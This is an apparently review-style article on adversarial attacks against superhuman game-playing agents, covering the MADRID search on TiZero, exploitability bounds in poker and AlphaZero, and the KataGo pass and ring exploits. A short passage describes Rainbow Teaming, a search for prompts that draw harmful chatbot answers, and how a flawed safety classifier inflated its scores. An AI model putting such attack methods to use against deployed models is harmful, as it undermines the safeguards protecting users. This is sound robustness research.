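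Regret estimates are noisier on some levels than on others, though. If each side scores 40% of the time from an open position and the true regret is still zero, the maximum over 31 tries averages about 1.3 instead of 0.9. Such levels are more likely to get a high estimate by luck, and mutating them will tend to produce levels that are just as open. Part of MADRID's lead could therefore come from finding positions where the result depends heavily on chance, rather than positions where TiZero plays worse.

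Samvelyan and colleagues ran three random seeds and show the standard error across them. The standard error indicates how much the average varies between runs, but not how much keeping the highest estimates inflates the results, because that inflation affects all three runs in the same way.

The videos are separate evidence that some of the weaknesses are real. In several levels, Samvelyan and colleagues saw TiZero's whole team run back towards its own goal, which lucky bounces would not cause. They also describe the offside passes as frequent. But the regret numbers could be inflated even if these mistakes are real, so the videos are little help in estimating the typical regret.

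### What a re-test would involve

The remedy is to replay each stored level in new matches and ignore the estimate that got it into the archive. Scores that were high only by luck would fall towards zero, leaving high scores only for levels that expose a real weakness. Neither the paper nor Samvelyan's thesis reports such a test.

It would not take much computation. With 25 new comparisons per level and the example's variance of 0.8, the standard error would be about 0.18. A full archive of 8,160 levels would need 408,000 short matches, while producing that archive took at least two million. Each of the 51 reference policies had 5,000 iterations, with eight matches per level.

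The public code for TiZero includes a command for playing matches between two agents on one's own computer. A re-test would also need the stored levels and the reference policies. Samvelyan and colleagues promised videos and code on the project's website in an earlier version of their paper, but only videos in the final version.

In Samvelyan's thesis, a second measure reversed a comparison between two versions of Rainbow Teaming, a later method based on MADRID that collects prompts that lead a chatbot to give harmful answers. One version kept the prompts whose answers got the highest "unsafe" score from a classifier called Llama Guard, while the other asked a language model which of two answers was more harmful. The first version did better when Llama Guard judged the results, but worse when GPT-4 did. The cause was probably a flaw in the classifier and not chance, but both this search and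 the football search can look better than they are if they are judged only by the measure used to select their results.

### Unusual positions and a familiar opponent

Even a level with high regret in every replay might not matter in a real match, because a team that keeps its shape may never get into most of MADRID's randomly generated positions. Critics of similar tests in Go and chess have raised the same objection. TiZero's training did vary the starting positions, but the random actions before some episodes are unlikely to have scattered two teams across the whole pitch.

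Each level also takes place at the beginning of a game, so TiZero's memory layer presumably starts out empty. In a real match, by the time the ball is loose in front of the opponents' goal, the network has information from earlier steps about how it got there. Some of the confused running might disappear if TiZero had reached the position through normal play. Taking starting positions from recorded matches, and replaying the preceding steps to fill the memory, would test this.

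Samvelyan and colleagues deliberately test unfamiliar positions because they want to know how a policy copes outside its training conditions. Even rare positions are useful for this. But predicting how often TiZero would lose matches requires knowing how often each position arises, which the regret estimates don't measure.

MADRID also varies the situation far more than the opponent, which is TiZero in every match. None of the reference policies was trained specifically to beat TiZero, and each plays for only 13 seconds. The results therefore don't show whether an opponent could steer a match from kick-off into one of the bad positions. Finding out would require searching over opponents' strategies, which other researchers have tried in different games.

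### Work on TiZero since 2024

Samvelyan and colleagues suggested retraining TiZero on the levels they had found as future work. Samvelyan's thesis, finished in October 2024, presents the same football results without any retraining, and there appears to be no published attempt since. Nobody seems to have tested whether TiZero would learn to avoid these mistakes, or whether retraining would introduce new ones.

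Samvelyan and his collaborators did take this step in Rainbow Teaming. They retrained the language model Llama 2-chat 7B on data from the first search, and when they ran the search again, it succeeded much less often. This suggests that a diverse collection of failures can be useful training material, although retraining a chatbot to refuse harmful requests is very different from teaching ten players when to stop sprinting.

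TiZero was still a reference point for football research a year after the MADRID study. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) describes it as state of the art and builds on it to try to make its training more efficient. The paper also cites fictitious cross-play, which combines self-play with training against a mixture of earlier policies and has won more than 94% of its matches in the same simulator. TiZero won about 95%, but the two win rates can't be used to rank the teams unless they faced the same opponents. The win rates also don't show whether the newer team shares TiZero's weaknesses, since TiZero already had an excellent record when MADRID found situations where it scored own goals.

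## Training one best opponent to measure how beatable AlphaZero is

MADRID changed the starting position and kept the opponent the same. Timbers and colleagues instead started every game in the normal way and trained one opponent to beat a fixed target as often as possible. Their strongest targets were replicas of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. The trained opponent's results give a lower bound on the target's exploitability, which nobody can calculate exactly for Go.

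### What poker researchers could calculate

Researchers completed an exact calculation for limit Texas hold'em in 2011. The game is small enough for this because its bet sizes are fixed, so a player never has more than three options. In the no-limit version, players can bet any number of their chips, which raises the number of decision points to about 10<sup>160</sup>. This makes an exact calculation infeasible, as it is for Go.

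Developers of no-limit programs therefore compared them by playing them against each other. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) offered an alternative called *local best response*, a simple opponent that requires no training but needs the probability that the target takes each action with each hand.

1. At the start, treat every hand that the target could hold as equally likely.
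2. After each action by the target, multiply the probability of each hand by the chance that the target would act this way with it, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. For each possible bet, calculate how often the target would fold, and how often one would win against the remaining hands if nobody bet again.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected gain, or fold if no action has a positive one.

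When there is no earlier bet to match, betting *a* chips into a pot of *P* chips has an expected gain of

f · P + (1 − f) · (w · (P + a) − (1 − w) · a),

where f is the chance that the target folds and w is the chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, the target would fold 40% of its hands to a bet of 100, and local best response would beat the rest 45% of the time. The bet is then worth 40 + 0.6 × (90 − 55) = 61 chips. If its chance of winning against all the target's hands is 50%, checking is worth only 50 chips, so it bets.

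Lisý and Bowling used this opponent against four programs from an annual poker competition, including the second- and third-placed programs of 2016. Each lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), while a player who folds every hand loses 0.75. In the competition, the top three had finished less than 0.024 big blinds per hand apart. The third-placed program, Act1, was the least exploitable of the four in these tests, even though the second-placed Slumbot had beaten it head to head.

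The results depended heavily on the settings. With 56 bet sizes available from the first round, local best response won 0.76 big blinds per hand from Slumbot. When Lisý and Bowling restricted it to checking or calling in the first two of the four rounds, it won 3.76. Without this restriction, it bets too much before it has enough information about the target's hand, because it looks only one action ahead.

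### How the learned opponent works

Local best response assumes that nobody bets again, a rule of thumb that suits poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced this rule with a neural network and the one-step look-ahead with a full tree search. Their method is called information-set Monte Carlo tree search best response (ISMCTS-BR). Before each of its moves, the attacker runs a tree search like KataGo's, using its own network to evaluate positions. At the target's turns, the search takes the move from the target's own policy. In games with hidden information, the search starts each path through the tree by drawing the hidden part at random, using the probabilities that follow from the target's policy and its moves so far. Go has no hidden information, so the search skips this step.

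After each game, the value head of the attacker's network learns to predict the final result, and the policy head learns to predict how the search divided its visits among the moves. A better network makes the next searches better, which produces better training data.

ISMCTS-BR differs from self-play training because it takes the target's moves from the target's own policy. Suppose a move loses to one correct reply and wins against all others. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find the correct reply, so it values the move at about −1 and rejects it. If the target finds the reply only 10% of the time, ISMCTS-BR values the move at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and will probably play it.

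The attacker must be able to query the target's policy at any position it considers. If querying is too slow, it can use an approximation of the policy. A poor approximation weakens the attacker, but results against the real target remain valid.

### Tests where the answer was known

Before attacking AlphaZero, Timbers and colleagues tried the method on policies whose exact exploitability they could look up or compute. The table shows their results for three very simple limit hold'em players, measured as losses in big blinds per hand, summed over the two seats.

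| Target | Exact best response | ISMCTS-BR | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.27 | 2.31 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 7.96 | 5.69 |

Local best response does well against the player who always calls, because its assumption that nobody bets again is then correct. Against the random player it misses over a third of the possible winnings, while ISMCTS-BR misses about a tenth.

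These targets ignore their cards, so Timbers and colleagues also tested policies that respond to the situation. They produced these policies with CFR+, an algorithm that approaches a Nash equilibrium over repeated passes, and stopped it after ten so that some weaknesses remained. In seven small games, ISMCTS-BR found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact value.

The method did less well in larger games. In chess, it got only 90% of the maximum score against an opponent that moved at random, although a perfect attacker would presumably win every game. In poker, it won 1.26 big blinds per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot. Local best response, with the same four options (fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything), had won 4.02 per hand from the original Slumbot when Lisý and Bowling set it to wait for two rounds.

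Timbers and colleagues compare their result with the versions of local best response that did not have to wait, which won at most 0.76. This fairly compares how well the methods work without tuning by poker experts. But the best attack determines how beatable Slumbot is, and a short hand-written rule had already won three times as much. The reconstruction may also play somewhat differently from the original.

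### The attack on AlphaZero

One of the two Go targets had a value head trained to predict the final result of each game, as in the original AlphaZero. The other's was trained to predict the program's own evaluation 25 moves later. When the two played each other, both examining 800 positions per move, the original design won only 23% of the time. Wang and colleagues estimate that with that much search, the original design plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman.

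During its own search, the attacker took AlphaZero's moves from the policy head instead of simulating AlphaZero's full search, so it was planning against a weaker version of its target. Simulating all 800 visits for every reply would have taken hundreds of times as much compute.

At the end of this training, the attacker won about 20% of its games against the original design and 40% against the other. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the original design is less exploitable, even though it loses most of its games against the other design. A developer who compared the two only by playing them against each other would therefore choose the more exploitable one.

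The attacker then trained in stages. It first played AlphaZero with a single visit, which means no search, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 visits, keeping its network from one stage to the next. As with TiZero's curriculum, the easy early stages probably helped by letting the attacker win sometimes while it was still weak.

Timbers and colleagues report an improved win rate of around 90% but don't state the number of visits. Wang and colleagues read the win rate from that paper's graph as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. The 65% figure is therefore safer to use for the full-strength target.

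A win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability when a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If there are no draws, an attacker that wins a share *p* of its games averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The fair value of Go is 0 when both players take black and white equally often. A 65% win rate therefore means the target's exploitability is at least 0.30 out of a possible 1, apart from chance variation in the measured win rate. Without search, the bound is 0.80.

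The same conversion weakens the comparison between the two designs. Win rates of 20% and 40% become −0.60 and −0.20, but exploitability can't be negative, because a copy of the target would win half its games against it. Both attackers did worse than such a copy, so the gap between their win rates might reflect a real difference in exploitability or just a difference in how easily they learned.

### Why a failed attack proves little

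Training an opponent gives a lower bound on how beatable a policy is, but that bound can be far below the true value, and there is no way to tell from the bound how far. For example, AlphaZero looked safe until the attacker was trained in stages.

An attack can lose to a very exploitable program, as Lisý and Bowling found in poker. Their target distinguished all possible hands but had planned for only a few bet sizes. When they limited their attack, local best response, to those same bet sizes, it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, although an exact calculation showed that a best response with the same limits would have won 0.09. When they allowed 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, local best response won 2.40.

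*DeepStack* (2017) shows how to report such a failure. Its poker program, which reached expert level in no-limit hold'em, beat local best response by over 0.35 big blinds per hand under various settings. The paper concludes that either the program is substantially less exploitable than its predecessors or finding its weaknesses takes a more sophisticated search.

Ten years after Lisý and Bowling's paper, researchers still work within these limits. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes exact exploitability for games more than 10,000 times the size of Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker with six cards. For larger games it uses matches between programs. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) does the same and notes that such matches are an imperfect substitute. *Regularized policy gradient with learned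 mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) still uses local best response for no-limit hold'em, and still restricts it to checking and calling in the first two rounds.

Other work trains attackers, as Timbers and colleagues did, but uses several per target. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which covers games with up to thousands of agents, trains three opponents by different methods and keeps the best result. Each result is a lower bound on how beatable the target is, so the highest is the most informative. Picking the highest of several noisy measurements can also inflate the result, as it does in MADRID's archive, but *Mean-Field Diffuser* averages over 1,000 episodes, compared with MADRID's four repeats, so luck affects it much less.

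*NashDreamer* (2026) uses ten attackers per policy in a bidding card game and a small version of Battleship. Using the average attacker instead of the strongest gave smaller exploitability estimates, but the same training method was the least exploitable every time. The paper also checks whether the attackers score at least as well against the policy as the policy does against itself. For one method, the average attacker failed this check in two of ten training runs, which suggests that the attackers' training budget was too small. The early attacks on AlphaZero would have failed the same check.

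Attackers do not always have to be sophisticated. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning opponent against frozen agents for the fighting game Street Fighter. Against agents whose two sides had learned independently, it succeeded 96% of the time on one side of the screen and 91% on the other. The paper reports these success rates as its exploitability figures. On the scale used here, they would be about 0.92 and 0.82 if there were no draws, so figures from different papers need converting before they can be compared.

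Underestimating exploitability can do more harm when the estimate is used as a training objective. *ApproxED* (2023) introduced methods that adjust policies to lower an exploitability estimate obtained from learned opponents. If those opponents miss an exploit, the objective doesn't penalize the policy for it.

### How regret compares with exploitability

MADRID's regret estimate is closely related to these bounds. It is a reference policy's score against TiZero from one level minus TiZero's score against itself from the same level. Since the self-play score doesn't depend on the reference policy, regret is highest for the policy that scores most against TiZero from that level, which is the best response. MADRID's 51 reference policies approximate the best response in football, as the trained attacker does in Go.

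The two quantities subtract different baselines, however. Exploitability compares the best response's score with the fair value, the result if both sides played perfectly. Regret compares it with the target's own score. Write V(b, T) for what the best response scores against the target from a level, V(T, T) for the target's score against itself, and v* for the fair value. Then

V(b, T) − V(T, T) = [V(b, T) − v*] + [v* − V(T, T)].

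The first bracket is how much the best response gains over the fair value, which is the local form of exploitability. The second is how far the target falls short of the fair value when it plays that side against itself. In this made-up football level, one team starts with an attack worth 0.4 under perfect play.

| Side the best response plays | Its score | Target's own score | Fair value | Regret | Gain over fair value |
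|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Defence | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | | 0.4 | 0.4 |

From the attacking side, half of the regret of 0.6 comes from the target's weak defence and half from the target's own poor attack. Exploitability counts only the weak defence. Averaged over both sides, regret and exploitability are equal, because in a zero-sum game the target's two self-play scores cancel out, and so do the two fair values. Some researchers define exploitability with the self-play baseline. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, averages how much each player would gain by switching to a best response. But the choice of baseline matters for MADRID, because it scores a single level from one side.

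Samvelyan and colleagues define regret as the gap between the target and an optimal policy, but they don't specify which opponent that policy is optimal against. It could be a best response to TiZero, or an equilibrium policy that is safe against every opponent. The rock-paper-scissors player who shows rock half the time and each other hand a quarter of the time loses an average of 0.25 per game to constant paper, but nothing to the equilibrium policy, which shows each hand equally often. The player's regret is therefore 0 under the equilibrium reading and 0.25 under the best-response reading, which is the only one of the two that ties regret to exploitability.

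Finally, exploitability in Go is measured in games that start from the empty board, so a position that AlphaZero misplays counts only if an opponent can lead the game there. MADRID can start directly from such a position, even if it would never occur in a match.

### Two exploits, one number

Suppose a program loses 95% of its games against exploit A and 80% against exploit B. The two exploits need different openings, so a player can't use both in one game, and no other strategy does better than A. On the scale from −1 to 1, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.60. A perfect best-response search would find A and give an exploitability of 0.90, but it wouldn't show that B exists.

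A quality-diversity archive could hold both exploits, as long as its features put them in different cells. If the archive sorted games only by length, and both exploits won in about 200 moves, A would still displace B.

Another program that also loses 95% of its games to A but has no other weakness would have the same exploitability, 0.90, so this measurement can't distinguish the two programs. If the developers of both programs fix only the weakness to A, the exploitability of this one falls to 0. The program with two weaknesses still loses 80% of its games to B, so its exploitability falls only to 0.60.

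If the exploits don't exclude each other, the best response may use both. Suppose an opponent tries A first and, when A fails, can still try B with its usual chance of success. It would win 1 − 0.05 × 0.20 = 99% of its games. The reported exploitability would be 0.98, and someone would have to look at the games to notice the two separate weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues recommend using the attacker's games to find where a target is weak.

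Actual training may not find A. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever starts to win, so a run that finds B early may keep refining it and end with a bound of 0.60.

Policies with nearly equal exploitability can also differ in how hard their weaknesses are to find. In Leduc hold'em, Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a player that always folds and against a policy from seven passes of CFR+. The two policies had exact exploitabilities of 1 and 1.01, but the attacker's learning curves showed that the CFR+ policy was harder to exploit. An opponent with little time to practise would therefore be a greater danger to the player that always folds than to the CFR+ policy.

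## The opponents that beat KataGo

Timbers and colleagues attacked a private copy of AlphaZero and gave few details of how it lost. Wang and colleagues trained attackers in a similar way against KataGo, which anyone can download, and published records of the games. Their first attacker exploited a flaw in how KataGo ends games. After they blocked that flaw, they used the same method to find a second exploit, which works even when KataGo searches far more than it needs to beat any human.

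### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board.

A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both, but a stone placed in one eye has no liberties while the other is open, so it can't stay. A group that can't avoid capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

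Players may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring used here, players get one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection surrounded only by their stones. White also gets a bonus (6.5 points in these experiments) because Black moves first.

When people play Go, they agree which stones are dead and remove them before scoring. Computer programs often use Tromp-Taylor rules, which need no agreement. Every stone still on the board counts as alive, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player.

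David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and many Go players, including professionals, use it to practise and to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues estimate that training its strongest network took at least 15,881 GPU-days on the V100, a data-centre graphics processor. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

### How the attacker trained

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and read its output, but had no access to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who can run a copy of KataGo has at least this much access.

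In self-play, a network plays both sides and can learn from both sides' moves. Here, the attacker played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns too would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Wang and colleagues call this *victim-play*.

The attacker's network started from random weights and was much smaller than its target, with six blocks of layers compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network. Like TiZero's beginner team, it would have learned little at first from wins and losses alone. But KataGo's training method also teaches a network to predict other things, such as which player will own each point at the end of the game, and the attacker could learn from these predictions even when it lost.

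Before each move, the attacker ran a tree search of 600 visits. As in the attack on AlphaZero, it took the target's replies from the policy head, which takes little compute but ignores the target's own search. A more accurate version runs a complete KataGo search for each reply, which could add about 2.5 million visits per move against a target that uses 4,096 visits.

The attacker sometimes failed to win from a winning position when it did not simulate KataGo's search, as happened in five games against KataGo with a million visits. When Wang and colleagues replayed these positions and simulated some of KataGo's search, the attacker found the right move in all five. Ten simulated visits were enough in two positions, while one needed 100,000.

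Finally, the attacker trained through a curriculum, starting against an early KataGo checkpoint and moving to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. The second attacker went through 28 stages. The first eleven used successively later checkpoints without search, and the rest used the strongest network with more and more visits, up to 131,072.

### Passing too early

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of KataGo's.

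*Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, describes an attacker that secures one corner, leaves KataGo the rest of the board, and scatters weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes before doing so. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game.

A made-up final position shows how much this matters, leaving aside White's bonus.

| Part of the board | Points | Human scoring | Tromp-Taylor scoring |
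|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's corner | 90 | Attacker | Attacker |
| Attacker's scattered stones | 20 | KataGo | Attacker |
| KataGo's stones | 60 | KataGo | KataGo |
| Empty points around the scattered stones | 191 | KataGo | Nobody |
| Result | 361 | KataGo wins 271–90 | Attacker wins 110–60 |

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the other three. After its last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% every time and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

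### The dispute over scoring

Wang's team at first reported only this exploit, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022). Go players objected on the web forum LessWrong, pointing out that KataGo had easily won these games under human scoring. Some argued that the attack worked only because the games used a scoring rule that KataGo had not trained for.

This last claim was wrong. KataGo trained under many rule sets, and its network receives the current rules as an input. The rules in these experiments were at least as common in its training as any others. Wang and colleagues had also turned off the options that make KataGo pass sooner for the convenience of human opponents.

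One critic noted that KataGo's training rules, unlike Tromp-Taylor, don't require players to capture dead stones inside territory surrounded by "pass-alive" groups, which the opponent couldn't capture even with unlimited moves in a row. But KataGo's surrounding stones in the published example were not pass-alive, so it would have lost under its training rules too, and the critic withdrew the objection.

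The effect of search also shows that the scoring rule isn't the whole explanation. A little search lets KataGo detect that it would lose if both sides passed, so it plays on. If it had only been playing by a different rule, search would not have changed its move.

The better objection is that the exploit hardly matters, because the policy head only suggests moves for the search to check, and few people run KataGo with almost no search. The 2022 paper reported that its adversary won more than half of its games against KataGo with enough search to be nearly superhuman, but a participant in the LessWrong discussion relayed that Wu couldn't get KataGo to pass in the published positions with even a tiny amount of search.

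Wang and colleagues later repeated their tests with settings closer to normal match play. When the attacker accurately simulated KataGo's search, it won 88% of games at eight visits and 8% at 16, and it could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more. The pass exploit is therefore a real failure under KataGo's own rules, but it only affects a low-search version that almost nobody uses.

### The patch and the second exploit

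To block the exploit, Wang and colleagues hardcoded a rule that lets KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. The first attacker lost all 1,600 of its games against this version. The patch made little difference to KataGo's general strength. The patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits.

They then trained a new attacker against the patched version. The team considered cancelling the run but kept it going, partly because it had idle GPUs, and a few days later the attacker's win rate jumped. One of the researchers recalled this in the comments under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a 2023 summary of the work by Gleave, McLean and colleagues.

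The new attacker leads KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group and then captures it. These are its results at 600 visits per move, with win rates converted to lower bounds on exploitability as they were for AlphaZero.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Win rate | Exploitability at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 0.91 |
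| Original | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.95 |
| Original | 1 million | 41 of 50 | 82% | 0.64 |
| Original | 10 million | 36 of 50 | 72% | 0.44 |

The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the true win rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, because KataGo takes more than an hour per move at that setting on a good home computer.

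Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's training compute. An earlier checkpoint, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of its games against the patched version at 4,096 visits.

More search helps KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten positions where KataGo had made its losing mistake with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

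### The ring trap, move by move

In the finished trap, KataGo's ring surrounds a small group of the attacker's stones, and more of the attacker's stones surround the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert Go player, explains one game in *Game analysis*. In that game, the attacker played White against the patched KataGo, which used 1,600 visits.

1. By move 9, the attacker has played several poor moves and KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90%. A strong human in its position would also have a large advantage.
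2. At move 20, the attacker starts building a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead. Elsewhere, the attacker plays mostly near the edges, which leaves KataGo in control of the centre.
3. At move 74, the attacker begins to use these "dead" stones as part of an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, it gradually surrounds KataGo's stones in the top left, which form a loop that connects back to itself.
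4. Until move 189, KataGo can still save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. Even someone who has played for only a few months might find such a move.
5. At move 189, the attacker closes the last way out. The game lasts another 109 moves, and the attacker wins by 83.5 points.

The attacker has time for this because KataGo often doesn't respond to the encirclement. Pelrine suspects this is partly because KataGo is strong in the centre, and a player can usually safely ignore a few moves in an area it dominates.

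In another game, the original KataGo, playing at 4,096 visits, repeatedly reversed its evaluation shortly before the capture. It put its chance of winning at 91% on move 248, below 1% on move 250, above 99% on move 254, below 1% on move 266, 99% on move 268, and below 1% on move 272. The attacker captured the ring on the next move.

The attacker also learned to set traps that KataGo has to search further ahead to detect. Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves in games that an earlier version of the attacker won against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 in games that the final version won against KataGo with ten million visits.

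### Why KataGo may misjudge rings

Wu hypothesises that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. Its layers pass information from each point to nearby points. In a ring, this information can travel all the way round to where it started, and the network may have no way to detect that it has already counted it. For example, it might count a ring with four liberties as having eight. Rings are rare in normal games, so self-play would seldom have corrected the mistake.

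Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error by comparing KataGo's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute) in pairs of almost identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring but did not affect the liberty counts, which groups were alive, or the best next moves. Many KataGo checkpoints still evaluated the two positions very differently.

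The clearest differences were in a few of layer 26's 256 channels, each of which holds one number for every point on the board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared KataGo with a later version that had trained on some ring positions. They did not stand out when the ring was already broken in both positions of a pair.

This links the channels to rings, but it doesn't show that they cause the mistake. The ring-trained networks began to differ from the others around layer 21, so layer 26 may only pass on an error from an earlier layer. The researchers didn't alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved, and they examined only a few positions. The comparison also doesn't test whether the network counts liberties twice. The layers' design seems unlikely to be the whole problem, because *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, reports that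 a Go program with a quite different kind of network was still vulnerable.

### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested the ring attacker, without further training, on two other superhuman Go programs. It won eight of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and five of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). In a reply to sceptics, Wang pointed out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank in the top 250. The attacker won at least that often against programs stronger than any human, although Wang, a weak amateur, could beat it himself.

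The low win rates don't mean that rings are less of a problem for these programs than for KataGo. The attacker's search simulated KataGo's replies even against other programs, so it planned for the wrong opponent. According to an experienced Go player who commented on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, all current neural-network Go programs badly misjudge the same final positions, but they choose differently among moves that look equally good. The attacker had memorised which moves KataGo tends to choose, so another program could spoil the trap by accident.

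Human players have shown that the weakness is widespread. Pelrine studied the attacker's games, then used the ring trap himself without a computer's help. *Human games*, on the project's website, lists his results. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the Go server KGS. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A top professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

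Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. In the KataGo game, he built the inner group by move 36 and surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat programs including Sai and FineArt.

A person can't memorise a program's exact replies as the attacker did, so these wins are strong evidence that the flaw is a general misjudgement of rings. They are also a better guide than the trained attacker's win rates of 6.1% and 3.5% to how dangerous the exploit is for other programs.

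### Why the ring exploit came second

The ring exploit already worked against the original KataGo, winning 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits. The first attack didn't find it because KataGo's early passing was much easier to exploit, and doing so already won nearly every game. Training therefore found the easier but less serious exploit first.

Midway through the second training run, the attacker was consistently beating KataGo playing without search by another method. It gave up most of the board, left many of its own stones open to capture, and trapped a large KataGo group that was running out of liberties. The group usually wasn't a ring. This method almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, and the attacker later switched mainly to trapping rings.

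The attack on AlphaZero may have stopped at a similar first exploit. Another commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* noted that an early version of that paper described an error in how AlphaZero evaluates passing at the end of a game. The commenter suggested that the attack might have found the ring exploit if it had got past this error, but nobody has tested this. The commenter also argued that such searches should return a list of distinct exploits.

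One way to build a list of weaknesses is to block each exploit and attack again. The NHL method did this automatically by changing the reward, while Wang's team wrote the block by hand, which requires understanding the exploit well enough to write a rule against it. A rule against early passing is fairly simple, but the team found no comparable rule for rings.

A patch also changes the target program, so it can create new weaknesses. In some positions, called *seki*, whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should pass, which the patch forbids. Wang and colleagues trained another attacker, starting from an early KataGo network, that consistently beat the patched version by setting up such positions but lost to the original. An exploit found after a patch therefore counts as a weakness of the original program only if it also works against that program, as the ring exploit does.

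## Why an opponent that beats a superhuman agent can lose to an amateur

The attacker that captures KataGo's ring-shaped groups of stones plays Go at roughly the level of a beginner. Gleave and colleagues had earlier seen something similar in simulated robots, where an attacker could win without standing up. In both cases, training rewarded the attacker only for beating one fixed target, and making that target fail was easier than playing well.

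### Robots that win from the floor

The targets in the robot study were policies that OpenAI researchers had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. Each player could sense its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints.

The blocker that won 86% of its contests without standing up was one of several such attackers. Another played goalkeeper in a penalty shootout. It never stood up or touched the kicker, yet it won more often against a typical target than ordinary goalkeepers did.

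The third contest was a form of sumo wrestling in which a player that falls over loses immediately. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. The first of three targets fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of matches, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack was therefore less reliable in this contest, whose rules required players not to fall over.

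The attack did worse still when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a target is easier to attack when the attacker controls more of what the target observes. The attacker controlled 24 of the observed numbers with two-legged bodies and 15 with four-legged ones. But Gleave and colleagues compared only two kinds of body, and four-legged robots are also harder to topple.

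Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, points out that these attackers don't look challenging to a person, so a human tester would have had trouble finding them.

### Blinding the target

The attackers might have won by physically blocking the target or by showing it something that confused it. To find out which, Gleave and colleagues built a "blinded" runner that used the same network as the original, but whose input always showed the blocker in a typical starting position. The table shows how often the blocker won.

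| | Normal runner | Blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | about 1% |

Blinding the runner to its opponent's position made it perform worse against a normal blocker, but it then won 99% of the time against the adversarial blocker. The runner had always been physically able to reach the finish line, and it fell because of how its network responded to the adversarial blocker's body position.

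The table also shows that the better blocker depends on the runner, so no single ranking of blockers holds against every runner. This resembles rock-paper-scissors, but it is not literally a cycle, because runners and blockers never swap roles.

Strange behaviour alone was not enough to win. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time in the blocking and sumo contests, but they won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts, where the goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score.

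Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the activity inside each target's network during normal play. Under this model, the target's activity was least probable against the attackers, but it was almost as improbable against random opponents. Many unfamiliar situations are evidently harmless to these targets, and training leads the attacker to the few that are not.

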